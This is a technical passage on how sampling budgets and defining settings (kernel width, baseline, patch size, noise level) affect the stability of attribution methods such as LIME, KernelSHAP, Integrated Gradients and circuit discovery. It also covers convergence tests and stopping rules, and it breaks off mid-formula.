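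The designed samples made a larger difference to the sign of the slope. With one feature, the correlation between the fitted line and the model can take only two values, one positive and one negative, depending on that sign. The reported averages therefore imply that ordinary LIME got the sign wrong in 13 of 100 runs at the first point and in about 30 at the point with the narrowest kernel. The designed samples appear to have avoided these errors.

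Both versions used ten samples, so the experiment compares their quality at the same sample count and does not measure how many evaluations the design saves. *Green LIME* reports no running times or energy use for it. The kernel widths also came from a procedure that runs LIME repeatedly, which the paper concedes would be unsuitable for a model that takes a lot of computation to run. The claim that the design significantly reduces computation is plausible but untested on a model with many features.

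The design can also change the quantity LIME estimates. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 0$, samples at −1 and 1 always give a slope of 1, whereas a large sample spread evenly between them gives 0.6. The two designs give similar slopes only when the model is close to linear in the chosen neighbourhood. *Green LIME* also reports cases where increasing the sample size made the fit worse, and attributes them to a poor choice of neighbourhood.

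Fan and colleagues timed SIM-Shapley, the batch method described earlier, on real datasets with 12 to 20 features. They ran each experiment 100 times and stopped every method at the same convergence threshold. They compared SIM-Shapley with KernelSHAP for single predictions and with SAGE, which attributes a model's performance over a whole dataset to its features. The table gives the average time in seconds for the stabilised version of SIM-Shapley, which also rejects unusually noisy batches.

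| Dataset | Whole dataset: SAGE | Whole dataset: SIM-Shapley | One prediction: KernelSHAP | One prediction: SIM-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 21.66 | 7.56 | 12.62 | 8.59 |
| German credit | 61.39 | 17.59 | 3.11 | 0.45 |
| Bank marketing | 171.39 | 37.16 | 7.49 | 2.30 |
| Airbnb listings | 32.80 | 4.87 | 3.20 | 1.62 |

The savings for single predictions range from 32% to 86%, but the KernelSHAP baseline lacked paired sampling and other improvements. Covert and Lee's ninefold average gain from pairing is larger than any of these speedups, although a user could add pairing to SIM-Shapley too. SIM-Shapley's scores correlated with KernelSHAP's estimates at 0.91 to 0.98, and those estimates again stand in for the exact Shapley values.

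The shared stopping threshold does not guarantee equal accuracy either. The stopping rule estimates the precision of the average over all batches, but the published algorithm returns its latest estimate, not that average. At the settings used, the formula in the convergence theorem implies that each update retains only a few per cent of the previous estimate's error. The returned scores therefore have roughly the sampling error of a single batch of ten coalitions per feature, however many batches the method has run.

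On emergency-department records with 56 variables, the methods ranked different features highest. SIM-Shapley and SAGE shared only three of their top ten features for the whole dataset, and SIM-Shapley and KernelSHAP shared six for a single patient. An emergency physician judged SIM-Shapley's highest-ranked features medically plausible, but plausibility is not enough to choose between two different lists that both look reasonable.

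### Circuits inside language models

Researchers also use attribution to find circuits, small networks of internal components that account for a particular model behaviour. They run the model on pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted so that the correct answer changes. The importance of a connection, or edge, is the change in output when that edge alone carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every edge, and GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges.

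Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all these effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by a gradient. This requires two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that saturation can make a single gradient underestimate an important edge, so the variant EAP-IG averages gradients at several steps between the two prompts. Researchers then average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the strongest edges. The number of prompt pairs is a sample count, and selecting the strongest edges can amplify small differences, as LASSO does in LIME.

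Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effect of the prompts in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by bootstrapping. They created 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts from it with replacement, then reran the whole EAP-IG procedure on each version. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

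| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a year with a later one | not reported | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |
| Identify the indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Match a verb to its subject | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |

The overall mean index is 0.56, or 0.50 without the perfect score for GPT-2 small. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.5 share two thirds of their edges. Many of the Llama circuits also had very high errors. In those cases the procedure mostly failed to find a good circuit, so the variation among them does not show that the model has many equally good ones.

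Some of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. By the square-root law, averaging over 100 prompts would leave a standard error of about 5% of the mean for the exact effects and 10% or more for the approximate ones.

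New datasets and paraphrased prompts gave higher mean indices, of 0.79 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues suggest that rewording prompts changes the general mechanism less than resampling changes the individual edges. But the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task fell from 66% to 15% with new datasets, so the data may have differed in other ways. *Demystifying Variance*, however, reports that rephrasing prompts often changes the circuit substantially, and proposes a method that reduces the variation from resampling using the same amount of compute as EAP-IG.

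Settings affected the circuits as much as data did. On the year task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges when it summed scores over prompts and replaced activations with their means. Replacing activations with their values from a corrupted prompt gave 16 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.57 with the first circuit, which implies that all 16 were among the original 28. Also switching from the sum to the median gave ten edges, only three of them from the original 28. All three circuits had errors of 19% or 20%.

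These comparisons changed how EAP-IG combines scores, which replacement values it uses or which gradient approximation it applies, but none varied its step count. They therefore mostly concern defining settings, and configurations that differ in those settings would not agree even with more prompts or steps.

Some edges were still robust when Méloux and colleagues varied several settings and the data together for GPT-2 small on the year task. The 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. About half of those 464 appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, but the most common edge appeared in 92%.

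### Agreement between wrong answers

Repeated runs show an estimator's variance but not its bias, which is the same in every run. For example, a method that always returned the same list of features would have a perfect Jaccard index for any model.

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is a similar case, because its circuit for matching verbs to subjects had just one edge, which every resampled dataset reproduced. A variant of EAP-IG that interpolates between internal activations instead of inputs found 21 edges on the same task. None was the original edge, yet the circuit error was slightly lower, at 5% instead of 6%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of the eight bootstrap results in the table, only the one-edge circuit meets this standard.

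Even when explanations agree closely across runs, their form may be unsuitable. S-LIME's feature lists for the sepsis model barely changed from run to run, but Zhou, Hooker and Wang warn that a linear model with a few features may approximate a recurrent network poorly.

Detecting bias requires comparing a method's scores with something other than more runs of the same method. In GPT-2 small, EAP's average scores were generally lower than the exact edge effects they were meant to approximate. Adding prompts would make those averages more repeatable but would not bring them closer to the exact values.

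## Experiments that vary settings one at a time

Rerunning a method with new seeds or more samples tests its budget settings. Measuring the effect of a defining setting, such as the patch size, requires changing it while holding everything else fixed. Bansal and colleagues varied both kinds of setting in *SAM*, which they describe as the first systematic study of how settings affect attribution maps.

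### The design of the SAM study

The study covers seven methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad, IG, sliding-patch occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. The first two have no settings to vary. Bansal and colleagues explained two standard ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a version of each made robust by adversarial training, which exposes a model to small pixel changes designed to fool it. The training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet. All experiments used the same 1,735 images, which all four classifiers label correctly.

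For each image, they made a reference map at one value of a setting, usually the default, and compared it with maps at other values. They measured similarity in three ways:

- the rank correlation between the pixel scores
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical maps

Two maps can differ in many pixels and still be equally good, so the researchers also scored each map's accuracy. The localisation score measures how well the map picks out the main object in the picture. The deletion score measures how fast the class probability falls as pixels are blanked out in order of attribution, and the insertion score measures how fast it rises as pixels are added to a blank image in the same order.

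The table gives results for ResNet-50 and its robust version, from the supplementary materials for *SAM* (2020). The spread is the standard deviation of each image's score across the values tried, averaged over all images. Each cell shows the standard classifier first and the robust one second.

| Setting | Values compared | Similarity (SSIM) | Insertion spread | Localisation spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
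| SmoothGrad copies | 50 to 800 | 0.79 / 0.98 | 0.039 / 0.009 | 0.114 / 0.061 |
| LIME seed | five seeds | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.042 / 0.042 | 0.157 / 0.136 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | five seeds | 0.72 / 0.95 | 0.056 / 0.023 | 0.189 / 0.094 |
| Patch size, small change | 52, 53 and 54 pixels | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.023 / 0.008 | 0.118 / 0.066 |
| Patch size, large change | 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.149 / 0.086 | 0.283 / 0.207 |

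Across all the accuracy scores, explanations of the robust classifiers were on average 2.4 times less variable, but the ratio was about 3.8 for the number of SmoothGrad copies and only about 1.2 for the LIME seed. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a model insensitive to noise in individual pixels but not to hiding whole patches or superpixels. A robust classifier therefore helps mainly with methods that rely on gradients.

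### Variation from too small a budget

Some of the variation in the table is sampling error. In the SmoothGrad experiment, the reference map averages 50 noisy copies and the others average 100 to 800. By the square-root law, the variance of a 50-copy map is 16 times that of an 800-copy map, so comparing the two mostly measures the noise in the reference. The result shows that 50 copies are too few for the standard ResNet-50, but it provides little evidence about how stable SmoothGrad is at 800 copies.

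The LIME seed is a similar case. Maps from different seeds had an average SSIM of only 0.56 on the standard ResNet-50, and for one image the similarity between a run with 500 samples and one with 1,000 was 0.09. However, the histograms of edge directions still correlated strongly, because LIME colours whole superpixels whose boundaries stay the same from run to run, so every map contains many of the same edges. A user who compares the maps by eye could also be misled by these shared edges and overlook large changes in the scores.

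Bansal and colleagues also warn that noise reduction can mislead users into concluding that a standard model and a robust one behave alike. As the number of noisy copies grew, the SmoothGrad map of the standard ResNet-50 became more like the plain gradient map of the robust ResNet-50, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to about 1.4 on average.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a result that helps explain this. Under mild conditions, SmoothGrad converges to the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output for an image is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that image. The robust classifiers already have smooth gradients, so some resemblance is expected. But the result holds only for signed gradients. Some versions of SmoothGrad average absolute values instead, and their maps are not the gradient of any smoothed model.

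### Variation from a changed target

Bansal and colleagues demonstrated the effect of patch size with two pictures of a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide. The ball was 19 pixels across in one picture and 84 in the other. They covered parts of each picture with square patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide.

For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball, because a wider patch overlaps the ball at more positions. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps it at 23 horizontal positions, and a patch 53 pixels wide overlaps it at 71. For the large ball, the three smallest patches produced blank maps, because even the 29-pixel patch hides only about 15% of the ball and the classifier still recognises the rest.

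The blank maps are numerically correct, because hiding any one small square barely changes the prediction, but they are useless for finding the ball. Bansal and colleagues point out that a user cannot match the patch size to the object without already knowing the object's size.

It is harder to argue that a one-pixel change amounts to asking a different question. Going from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps almost identical, yet the localisation scores varied considerably. The main text of *SAM* reports this spread as about 10% of the mean score, but the supplementary figures imply a spread of 0.09 to 0.12 for the standard classifiers, which is about a quarter of the mean.

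Localisation measures typically draw a boundary where scores cross a threshold, so a tiny change in the scores can move the boundary a long way. The stride may also contribute. With a stride of 3, a 53-pixel patch gives a 58 × 58 grid of positions and a 54-pixel patch gives a 57 × 57 grid, and the software stretches both to the full width of the image. Part of the spread may therefore come from the scoring and resizing rather than from differences in what the patches reveal about the model.

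Meaningful Perturbation removes a region of an image by blurring it, and coarse shapes stay visible unless the blur radius is large. Bansal and colleagues compared radii of 5, 10 and 30. Larger radii made the maps for the standard ResNet-50 more scattered but made those for the robust version smoother and more compact. A radius chosen because it gives compact maps on one model could therefore give scattered ones on another.

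The effect of the iteration count depended on the model. On the robust ResNet-50, the mask settled within about ten iterations, so the default of 300 was more than enough. On the standard ResNet-50, the mask never settled. For a photograph of a couch, it was clean at iterations 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at 289, 309, 319 and 449. Running longer would not have helped, because the result depended on when the user stopped.

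The method's inventors start the search from a circular mask that already suppresses the prediction by 99%. Bansal and colleagues argue that this biases the result towards objects in the centre of the image, so they also tried random starting masks. These remove the bias but make the result depend on the seed. For one image, maps from different seeds had an SSIM of just 0.0008.

Bansal and colleagues also changed SmoothGrad's noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.3, and the maps of the standard classifiers changed a great deal. These runs used the default of 50 copies, which the earlier experiment had shown to be noisy. Some of the change would probably have appeared in a rerun at 0.2 with a new seed, but they report no such control. Experiments on defining settings need enough samples to make the sampling error small, because otherwise ordinary noise can be mistaken for an effect of the new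 value.

### What the ratio of 130 measures

Bansal and colleagues then ranked the settings by how much they affect accuracy. In LIME, changing the number of superpixels moved the insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. In Meaningful Perturbation, changing the iteration count moved it 74 times as much as changing the seed did, and changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much.

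These ratios compare averages over the whole dataset, so they understate the seed's effect on individual images. Bansal and colleagues averaged the insertion scores of all 1,735 images for each value of a setting, then measured how much this average varied between values. A new seed raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others, so its effects mostly cancel in the average. A new superpixel count can shift the scores of many images in the same direction, which changes the average.

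The supplementary figures allow a rough correction. A new LIME seed typically changes a single image's insertion score by 0.043. If the errors on different images are independent, averaging over the 1735 images divides this by $\sqrt{1735} \approx 42$, to about 0.001. A spread 130.5 times as large is about 0.14, only about three times the seed's effect on a single image.

The true ratio for single images could be higher because the 0.14 excludes superpixel effects that cancel out between images. The same correction gives at least 1.8 for the iteration count and at least 0.4 for the blur radius, so it is unclear whether the seed or the blur radius matters more for a single explanation. A doctor looking at one heatmap therefore has to take the seed into account, even though someone comparing methods over a dataset can largely ignore it.

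### LIME's kernel width

*SAM* did not vary LIME's kernel width. The function $f(x) = \sin x$ at $x = 0$ shows how far the width can move LIME's target when sampling error plays no part. If LIME spreads its samples evenly over a very wide range and weights them by $\exp(-x^2/\nu^2)$, the fitted slope approaches $e^{-\nu^2/4}$ as the number of samples grows:

| Kernel width $\nu$ | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
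|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with unlimited samples | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

A narrow kernel recovers the function's true slope at 0, which is 1, while a wide kernel averages over several waves and gives a slope near 0. Both slopes accurately describe the function, but at different scales.

*OptiLIME* automates the choice of kernel width. The user sets a minimum $R^2$, the share of the output's variation that the linear model explains. A search looks for the widest, and so most stable, kernel that reaches this fit. In a test on a wavy one-variable function, stability rose and fit fell fairly steadily as the kernel widened, although both curves were noisy.

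The all-zero explanations that Gaudel et al. got at a very small width seem to contradict this, but the penalty term in LIME's regression probably caused them. *OptiLIME* recommends removing the penalty because its purpose is to limit the effect of random noise, and the model's outputs contain none.

In a medical example, a search chose the kernel width for each person's explanation, with a target $R^2$ of 0.9. The model being explained predicts the risk of death from 79 features. In one person's explanation, ageing from 65 to 66 raised the risk by 3.56 points. In another's, ageing from 49 to 50 raised it by only 0.79. The search took about two minutes per person on a laptop and chose a narrower kernel for the second person, probably because the model is less linear near that person's data. The two effects therefore describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, and part of the difference between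 them may come from the kernel widths rather than the ages.

The method replaces the choice of a kernel width with the choice of an $R^2$ target. The target is easier to interpret, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.8. *OptiLIME* acknowledges that a lower target makes the explanation more global, because the line then averages over many local bends in the model.

In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to make the explanation depend less on the width. To measure this dependence, they drew 5,000 pairs of widths from a plausible range, divided the distance between each pair's explanations by the difference in width, and took the median of these ratios. Each explanation used 1,000 samples to limit the sampling error. They used the median because they found the largest possible ratio too hard to compute, but a median can miss an abrupt change in a small part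 of the range.

BayLIME combines LIME's estimate with prior knowledge about which features matter. For one feature with standardised values and a constant sample weight $w$, the combined score is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior score, $\hat\beta$ is LIME's estimate from $n$ samples, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ express confidence in each. With $n = 1{,}000$, $w = 0.1$ and $\lambda/\alpha = 20$, the prior supplies 17% of the result. With $\lambda/\alpha = 200$ it supplies 67%.

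In the test, BayLIME was less sensitive to the width than LIME only when it had an informative prior. Without one, the two were about equally sensitive. This follows from the formula, because the prior stays fixed when the width changes, so the result becomes more robust as it relies less on the new samples.

Zhao and colleagues took the prior in this test from earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. Those explanations must also have used some kernel width, so some of the dependence on the width now comes through the prior. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that discarding evidence without good reason would be unwise.

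The sine example shows that an explanation can be stable at widths that are too large to capture local behavior. The slope stays almost 0 between widths of 4 and 5, so it would pass a robustness test over that range. A user who looks for a range of widths where the explanation stops changing could choose this one and conclude that $x$ has no effect.

Changing the kernel width affects some inputs more than others. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) illustrates this with a function of two variables in which one class forms a band between two regions of the other. Narrow and wide kernels give similar attributions well inside a region, but substantially different ones near a boundary. The paper's own method stays stable near boundaries by reporting smaller attributions where the function changes quickly, so those attributions no longer describe how steep the function is there.

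*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) compared kernel widths on simulated data, where the correct local structure was known, and found that narrower kernels recovered it more clearly. It also notes that no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted for real data, where nobody knows the structure in advance.

### Baselines and noise levels

Adding steps to IG brings its scores closer to the exact values for the chosen baseline, but it doesn't make the scores from different baselines agree. The toy loan network from the discussion of exact IG has the output $\max(0,\, -1.7a + b + 3)$ for an applicant of age $a$ with an income of $b$ thousand dollars. The table shows attributions for the output of 2 for a 30-year-old earning \$50,000, with two other applicants as baselines.

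| Baseline applicant | Output at baseline | Score for age | Score for income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years old, \$30,000 | 0 | −11.33 | 13.33 | 2 |
| 40 years old, \$70,000 | 5 | 17 | −20 | −3 |

Both pairs of scores are exact, but every sign in one pair is reversed in the other. The 30-year-old is older and earns more than the first applicant, but she is younger and earns less than the second. Readers can't interpret either row without knowing which applicant she is being compared with.

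Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that any baseline is permissible as long as the user reads the scores as explaining the difference from that baseline, just as a car's speed is meaningful only relative to something else. They reject the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to choose a baseline with an output near zero. For example, an object detector returns boxes and class scores even for a black image, and it is very hard to find an input for which all its outputs are zero.

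Cui and Fan still prefer a black image as the usual baseline for pictures because they consider a pixel value of 0 the natural reference for both people and models. Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels are features too. IG multiplies each average gradient by the difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always gets a score of 0 with a black baseline, even if the model relies on it to recognise a black cat.

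The same multiplication affects the results in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applied IG to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic flow. With the system's average state as the baseline, all three variables seemed unimportant near the centre of the system's range, because inputs there differ little from the baseline. The paper lists other reasonable baselines for weather and climate models, including the normal conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast and another run from the same set of forecasts. It counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because the baseline "states the question being asked", but warns that an average state may never occur physically.

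For classifiers of tissue slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) chooses the baseline to suit the diagnosis. It explains slides with tumours relative to patches from slides without them, because a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning in the model's internal representation and the dataset average leans towards the more common class. This baseline suits a pathologist asking what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, but it would not suit someone asking why the model chose one type of tumour over another.

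Other researchers see the dependence on the baseline as a weakness to reduce. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that average IG over many baselines, then proposes defining the reference by the model's predicted probabilities instead of by an input. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single baseline, but the user must still choose the baselines and their weights. In the one-variable example, the IG score is 1 with a baseline of 0 and 0 with a baseline of 1. Averaging them gives 0.5, a score that neither comparison supports on its own.

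The noise level in SmoothGrad presents the same difficulty and has a less natural interpretation. It sets how far from the input to average, but few users have a reason to choose a distance of 0.15 over 0.2. Removing the speckle may not even be an improvement. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the speckle reflects real features the model has learned or only a limitation of gradient methods. If it reflects learned features, a higher noise level hides part of the model's behaviour.

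*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) offers two ways to avoid choosing an arbitrary noise level. The first raises the noise until the uncertainty in the model's predictions levels off. The second draws noise levels at random between 0 and 1 and averages over them. Both are reproducible, but each also changes the quantity being estimated. In the same one-variable example, averaging SmoothGrad evenly over all noise levels from 0 to 1 gives 0.047, compared with 0.023 at a level of 0.5 and 0.159 at 1.

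### Is the sensitivity a defect?

Bansal and colleagues treat sensitivity to settings as a defect. They argue that an explanation should be reproducible and should not depend on arbitrary choices, and they propose sensitivity as a measure of a method's quality. Their argument is strongest for users who have no basis for choosing a setting. If a doctor cannot say why the patch should be 29 pixels wide instead of 41, and the two widths produce maps that highlight different tissue, neither map alone justifies a conclusion.

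Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, argue that every attribution method needs assumptions about what a missing feature means, what to compare the input with and which neighbourhood counts as local. If two explanations rest on different assumptions, their disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model". They don't think these assumptions can be eliminated, and they want researchers to report them.

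Sensitivity has a problem as a quality measure because a method can score perfectly by ignoring the model. Sarpong and Commey cite guided backpropagation as an example. It modifies the gradient as it passes back through the network, and has no noise level, patch size or seed to choose. But on standard image classifiers, replacing the model's weights with random numbers leaves its maps looking much the same. BayLIME with a very strong prior would be similarly insensitive.

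Disagreement between explanations can also reflect the model, not just the choice of settings. For a linear model, SmoothGrad gives the same map at every noise level, and LIME without a regularization penalty gives the same slopes at every kernel width. If the results still differ once sampling error is negligible, the model must be nonlinear at those scales. In *SAM*, the same changes in noise level and blur radius had very different effects on the explanations of standard and robust classifiers, so the size of the disagreement gave information about the models.

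Whether sensitivity to a setting is a defect depends largely on whether the user can explain what each value means. A pathologist can explain why healthy tissue is the right baseline, so a different result from another baseline answers a different question. Users often have no such reason for choosing a particular noise level or kernel width. The variation across defensible values is then part of the explanation's uncertainty, and showing a map for only one value understates it.

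## Tests of convergence and rules for stopping

Scores from a run with too few steps or samples have the same form as scores from a run with enough, so users need a test to tell the two apart. Convergence tests work only for budget settings, such as step and sample counts.

### The completeness gap and the 5% rule

The usual test for IG is to divide the completeness gap by the change in output from baseline to input. If the result is more than 5% in either direction, the user raises the step count and runs the method again. The 5% figure comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who wrote that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral "within 5%". They advised developers to check that the scores approximately add up to the change in output, and to add steps if they don't. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network.

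The test needs only two extra forward passes, one on the input and one on the baseline. Captum reports a gap for every input only when the user requests it, and gives it as a difference in output, which the user has to convert to a percentage.

A large gap proves that some scores are wrong, but the gap can also be small because errors cancel out. The 5% tolerance is also loose for individual features. If a text has 100 words and the output changes by 0.9, the average score is 0.009 per word. A 5% gap is 0.045, five times that average, and the whole error could fall on one word.

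The percentage is misleading when the output barely changes. Suppose two features have scores of 0.50 and −0.49, so the output changes by only 0.01. A gap of 0.002 is 20% of that change and fails the test, although it is tiny compared with either score. Dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute scores is more informative here and gives 0.2%.

### The doubling test

The doubling test runs IG with $m$ steps and again with $2m$, then compares the two sets of scores feature by feature. The user can compare their values, their ranks or the overlap between their top $k$ features. These measures can disagree, as two invented examples with five features show:

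| | Scores with $m$ steps | Scores with $2m$ steps | Change in values | Rank correlation | Jaccard index of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.40, 0.21, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.41, 0.20, 0.21, 0.05, 0.01 | 3% | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| All scores halve | 0.40, 0.21, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.105, 0.10, 0.025, 0.005 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The change in values is the length of the difference between the two score vectors, divided by the length of the second. In the near-tie, the values have nearly settled but the top two features have changed. When all the scores halve, the ranking stays the same even though every score was twice as large as it should be. Users should therefore test whichever result they will report, the values or the list of features.

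If the error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, the change between the runs with $m$ and $2m$ steps equals the error that remains with $2m$ steps. If it shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$, the change is three times the remaining error, so the test overestimates that error.

The doubling test can detect errors that cancel in the completeness gap. For the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1^2 - x_2^2$ from the analysis of step counts, the gap is 0 at every step count. But going from 10 to 20 steps changes the scores from 2.1 and −0.1 to 2.05 and −0.05. The change of 0.05 in each score equals the error left at 20 steps.

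The doubling test can also pass when the gap is large. For $\max(0, x - 0.93)$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the right-hand rule returns 0.10 with both 10 and 20 steps. Doubling the steps doesn't change the score, although the correct score is 0.07 and the gap is 43%. Something similar can happen in real networks. In the digit classifier that Liu and colleagues studied, all the pathway contributions were exactly 0 for 38 images with 16 steps, and probably with 8 too. In a comparison of those two runs, the scores would have appeared to converge.

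It is therefore safer to require both a small gap and a small change when the step count doubles. With the right-hand or trapezoid rule, a run of $2m$ steps can reuse all the points from a run of $m$ steps, so the two together take about $2m$ gradients. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, Captum's default, places its points differently at each step count, so the two runs take $3m$. Even without reuse, doubling from 32 to 256 steps takes 480 gradients in total, less than twice the 256 needed for the last run alone.

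### Why the sum is no test for KernelSHAP

The sum of the scores cannot show whether KernelSHAP has converged, because its regression has the correct total as a constraint. Let $\Delta = v(\mathbf 1) - v(\mathbf 0)$ be that total. Adding up the scores in the formula for the solution gives

$$\mathbf 1^\top \hat\beta = \mathbf 1^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b \;-\; \mathbf 1^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1 \cdot \frac{\mathbf 1^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - \Delta}{\mathbf 1^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1} = \Delta.$$

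The terms with $\hat b$ cancel, and $\hat b$ is the only part that depends on the outputs for the sampled coalitions. Replacing those outputs with random numbers would make the scores meaningless, but their sum would still be correct. An incorrect sum would point to a bug or to rounding. Some software imposes the constraint by giving the empty and full coalitions a very large weight, such as a million. The sum is then approximate, but the small difference still does not measure sampling error.

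### Covert and Lee's stopping rule and forecast

Covert and Lee compare the sampling error with the range of the scores. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s estimate, their rule stops sampling when

$$\max_i \sigma_i < t\,\Bigl(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\Bigr).$$

They suggest $t = 0.01$. If the scores run from −0.10 to 0.20, the range is 0.30, so sampling continues until the largest standard deviation is below 0.003.

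Because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of samples, the user can also forecast when the run will stop. After $n$ samples, the total needed is about

$$\hat N = n \left( \frac{\max_i \sigma_i}{t\,(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i)} \right)^2.$$

Suppose the largest standard deviation after 2,000 samples is 0.006 and the range is 0.30. With $t = 0.01$, the forecast is $2{,}000 \times (0.006/0.003)^2 = 8{,}000$ samples in all, or 6,000 more. Setting $t = 0.005$ would raise the total to 32,000. With $t = 0.02$, the run could stop almost immediately. With paired sampling, Covert and Lee's algorithm counts a coalition and its complement as one sample, so 8,000 samples means 16,000 coalitions.

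The unbiased version of KernelSHAP has a simple formula for the standard deviations of its estimates. For the original version, Covert and Lee divide the $n$ samples into batches of $m$ and solve the regression separately in each batch. They multiply the variance of the batch results by $m/n$ to estimate the variance of the full run. For example, if 20 batches of 100 samples give scores with a standard deviation of 0.027, the standard deviation for the full run of 2,000 samples is about $0.027 \times \sqrt{100/2{,}000} = 0.006$. The batches use the same coalitions as the full run, so the test needs no extra model evaluations.

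A standard deviation estimated from twenty batches is accurate only to within about 16%, and the forecast depends on its square. The forecast of 8,000 could therefore easily have been 5,600 or 10,800.

Covert and Lee compared their forecasts with the number of samples that runs actually needed, both for single predictions on the census income data and for two methods that explain a model over a whole dataset. In all three cases, the forecasts were too high at first, then became less biased and less variable as samples accumulated. Part of the early bias may come from using the largest of several noisy standard deviations, which tends to be an overestimate. An early forecast is therefore more useful for planning running time than for setting the exact sample count.

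The rule gives little assurance about small scores. In the example, a feature with a true score of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.003 would get the wrong sign in about 5% of runs. The rule also fails if all the features have equal Shapley values, because the range of the estimates is then only noise. That range shrinks as fast as the standard deviation, so the ratio never approaches 0.01 and the run needs a cap on its length. If every coalition uses the same background rows, the standard deviation also leaves out the error from choosing those rows.

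### Iterative estimation in shapr

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, adapted the rule to explain many predictions at once. Their software, an R package with a Python interface, fills in unknown features in a way that respects correlations between them. This often makes each coalition slow to evaluate, so stopping early can save a lot of time. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample an initial set of coalitions and estimate the Shapley values of every prediction.
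2. Bootstrap those coalitions to estimate the standard deviation of each score.
3. For each prediction, divide the largest standard deviation by the range of the scores. Stop if the median of these ratios over all predictions is below $t$.
4. Otherwise, estimate how many more coalitions the run needs, add some of them and repeat.

Jullum and colleagues demonstrate this on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals from seven features, which have 128 possible coalitions. They explained 146 predictions with a threshold of 0.02. After 66 coalitions, the software estimated that all 62 remaining ones would be needed. It added only 24 as a precaution, and the ratio fell to 0.019, so the run stopped at 90 coalitions, 38 fewer than estimated.

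The median rule allows up to half of the predictions to miss the threshold, by any amount. Precision can vary widely within one run. At an earlier stage of the bicycle example, with 40 coalitions, the trend score for one day was −2,049 rentals with a standard deviation of 80. The temperature score for another day was −550 with a standard deviation of 493. Anyone acting on a single explanation should check its standard deviations, which the software also returns.

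Iteration isn't worthwhile for small problems. With five or fewer features there are at most 32 coalitions, and Jullum and colleagues note that the bootstrap often takes more time than stopping early would save, so their software evaluates all of them. Aanes pointed out that an ordinary bootstrap can also overstate the remaining error when a run has already sampled most of the coalitions, which can keep the run going longer than necessary.

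### Tests for LIME

Covert and Lee expected that similar rules could work for LIME. However, precise coefficients would not make LIME's feature selection stable, so the selection needs its own test.

S-LIME, the method of Zhou, Hooker and Wang, tests each selection as it happens. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two strongest correlations with the part of the output not yet explained, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation that one sample contributes to their difference. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

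$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{n}},$$

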